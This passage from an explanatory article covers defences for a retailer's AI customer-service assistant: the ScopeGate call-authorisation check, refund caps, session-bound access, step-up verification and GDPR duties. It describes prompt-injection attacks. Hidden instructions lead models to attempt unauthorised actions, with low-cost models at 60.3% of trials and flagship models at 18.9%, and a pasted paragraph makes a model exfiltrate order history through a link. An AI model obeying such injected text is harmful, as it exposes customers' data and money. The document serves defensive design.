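ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to get around it. A model that could read the reason for each refusal then attacked it over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised calls the model made. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests were small, and ScopeGate's own developer ran them. But this kind of check gives the same answer to the same call every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a call, though repetition might work against a model.

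Programming mistakes are still a risk. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a refund amount of "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number". The code rejected amounts greater than the limit, but checking whether NaN is greater than any number always returns false. The corrected code accepts only finite numbers between zero and the limit.

These checks matter most for companies that use inexpensive models. In the tests Mellafe Zuvic cites, hidden instructions presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Some models in both groups did much worse than average.

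### What each visitor may do

The table shows how the retailer might set access for four kinds of visitor. The server determines which row applies, and nothing in the chat can change it. The amounts are examples.

| Visitor | Can look up | Can do | Refund cap | Goes to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Published pages, product prices | Ask for a call back | No refunds | Questions the pages don't answer |
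| Has an order number only | Delivery stage, such as "out for delivery" | Have a sign-in link sent to the email address on file | No refunds | Customers who can't sign in |
| Signed in | Items, dates, prices and status of own orders | Return an item, change the delivery day, cancel before dispatch | $500 in any 30 days | Higher refunds, exceptions to the rules |
| Step-up verified | Also own delivery address and invoices | Also change the delivery address before dispatch | $2,000 in any 30 days | Higher refunds, refunds to a new card |

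An order number is weak proof of identity because it appears on parcels and in emails, and a script can guess it if the retailer numbers orders in sequence. With 8 million orders and seven-digit numbers, four out of five random guesses would match a real order. An order number alone should therefore reveal only the delivery stage, without a name or an item. The same limit suits customers who write by email, because an email doesn't come with a login session. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) has a similar rule that an identity with no user attached can never pass a check that requires a user.

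Step-up verification asks a signed-in customer for stronger proof before a sensitive step. A passkey, which is a login key kept on the customer's device, works well because it works only on the retailer's genuine site, so a fake site can't collect it. The retailer can also send a code to a phone number that has been on file for some time, but it must never send the code to an address given in the chat, which is what Meta's account recovery assistant did. The customer should enter the proof on a separate page, because a code typed into the chat ends up in the transcript and the model could be persuaded to accept a false one. The server then records the result, which should cover one action and expire within minutes.

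The caps apply to a 30-day total because a visitor could get around a $500 cap on each refund by asking for 20 refunds and getting $10,000. Refunds to the original card for returned goods are fairly safe without a cap. The cap matters more when the retailer refunds a broken item without collecting it, or when its own code has a mistake. An attacker with many accounts could stay below every individual cap, so the retailer also needs a daily limit on refunds across the whole assistant. Once refunds reach that limit, staff approve any more that day.

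OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe ones. If the assistant handles 300 refunds a day and 5% exceed the refund cap, employees have 15 to review and enough time to check each one properly. If the cap were low enough to send them all 300, they would probably review them less carefully.

### Two million customers or one

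Suppose the retailer has 2 million customers with an average of four orders each. The table compares what a fully deceived model could reach in one session under two kinds of access: a service identity that can read every order, and access bound to the customer's session.

| | Service identity | Session-bound access |
|---|---|---|
| Customers within reach | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| Orders within reach | 8,000,000 | About 4 |
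| Other customers exposed by 20 lookups, one customer each | 20 | 0 |
| Other customers exposed by 20 lookups, 500 customers each | 10,000 | 0 |

At one lookup per second, an attacker would need about 23 days to extract all 2 million records through a tool that returns one customer at a time, but only 67 minutes if it returns 500. Limits on lookups give the retailer more time to notice the attack, while session-bound access prevents the exposure even if nobody notices.

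This depends on the software connecting each lookup to the right session. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) studied servers that provide tools to AI agents. Some kept the first caller's authorisation and let later callers use it. A retailer with this flaw could answer one customer's question with the previous customer's permissions. The server has to check who is asking every time a new caller connects.

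Some older order systems accept only one service account and can't tell customers apart. The retailer can put an intermediary in front of such a system to hold the password and forward only requests about the signed-in customer's own orders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that keep credentials with an intermediary. The model then has no password to reveal, but a mistake in the intermediary could still expose all 2 million customers, so replacing the shared account is safer when the retailer can afford it.

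### When the login doesn't identify the right person

A session identifies an account that more than one person may use. Suppose a couple shares a login and then separates. If one of them orders furniture for a new home, the other can ask the assistant about the order. The website's order page has the same problem, but the assistant shouldn't make it worse by giving out the new address. Under the table's rules, addresses require step-up verification, though this fails if the codes go to the former partner's phone. Separate logins within a household account work better, with each person's orders hidden from the other unless the buyer shares them. However, someone waiting at home for a delivery then can't check the time unless the buyer has shared the order.

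A caller may also have a good reason to ask about another person's order. Suppose a woman phones about her father's sofa and knows the order number and his address. A fraudster could also know these details, so she should hear only the delivery stage. If her father reads her a code from his phone, she will pass the check, but this teaches customers to give codes to callers. Authorising her through his own account, for one order and a limited time, is better. He might let her change the delivery day but not request a refund. If he can't use the website, an employee can call him on the number on file or check a power of attorney.

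Under session-bound access, a thief who steals a customer's session can reach only that customer's orders. The other checks keep the address hidden and send refunds to the original card, but the thief can still see what the customer bought or cancel orders out of spite. The retailer should email the customer after every change and end all open sessions when the password changes. Each step-up check should cover a single action, because a thief using the same session could exploit a check that unlocked the account for an hour.

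Session-bound access doesn't protect a customer who pastes hostile text, because the session and the data both belong to that customer. For example, a website might promise a discount to anyone who pastes a paragraph into the retailer's chat, and the paragraph might tell the model to put the customer's order history in a link. Field limits reduce what the link can contain, and blocking outside images and links in the chat window stops the data from leaving this way. Context minimization would also delete the pasted paragraph before the model wrote its answer. If the text asks for a return, the confirmation panel gives the customer a chance to stop it. Customers who see these panels constantly may click without reading, so the retailer should use them only for changes, not lookups.

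### What data-protection law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Looking up a record counts as processing. The assistant doesn't need the customer's phone number or an order from six years ago to handle a return, so a returns tool that gives these to the model is hard to justify.

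The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data against unauthorised or unlawful processing and accidental loss. ISW Legal's *Article 32 Security of processing* summarises that article as a duty to take measures proportionate to the risk to individuals, such as encryption, access control and regular testing. The law takes the cost of these measures into account. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only the data that each purpose needs and to limit access to it accordingly.

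None of these articles mentions chatbots or requires a company to bind lookups to a session. The retailer would still have a weak argument if it claimed that a service identity processes only the records it opens, because Article 25 also covers the accessibility of personal data, and the retailer could limit each conversation to one customer's records at modest cost. A court might also ask why the chat had wider access than the website's order page.

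*AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (EDPB Support Pool of Experts, 2025) applies the regulation to a similar case, a kitchen-equipment company whose chatbot can search its customer database. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators, but outside contractors wrote the report and their views aren't necessarily the board's, according to the EDPB Support Pool of Experts web page. The contractors restrict the chatbot to signed-in customers but still rate every risk they identify as high, because the harm would be significant even though its probability is low. They find enough reason to start a data protection impact assessment, which the regulation requires when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

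The protective measures lower the contractors' rating only to medium, which the imaginary company still doesn't accept. The contractors invented the scores to illustrate the method, so the result is weak evidence about real chatbots. Their table of measures for this chatbot includes access controls and a filtered customer database, but no rule that each lookup return only the signed-in customer's records. Adding that rule would reduce both the chance of a leak between customers and the number of people affected. Companies must also be able to show that they comply, so the retailer should keep its access table with the assessment, and the results of tests in which one customer's session requests another customer's order.
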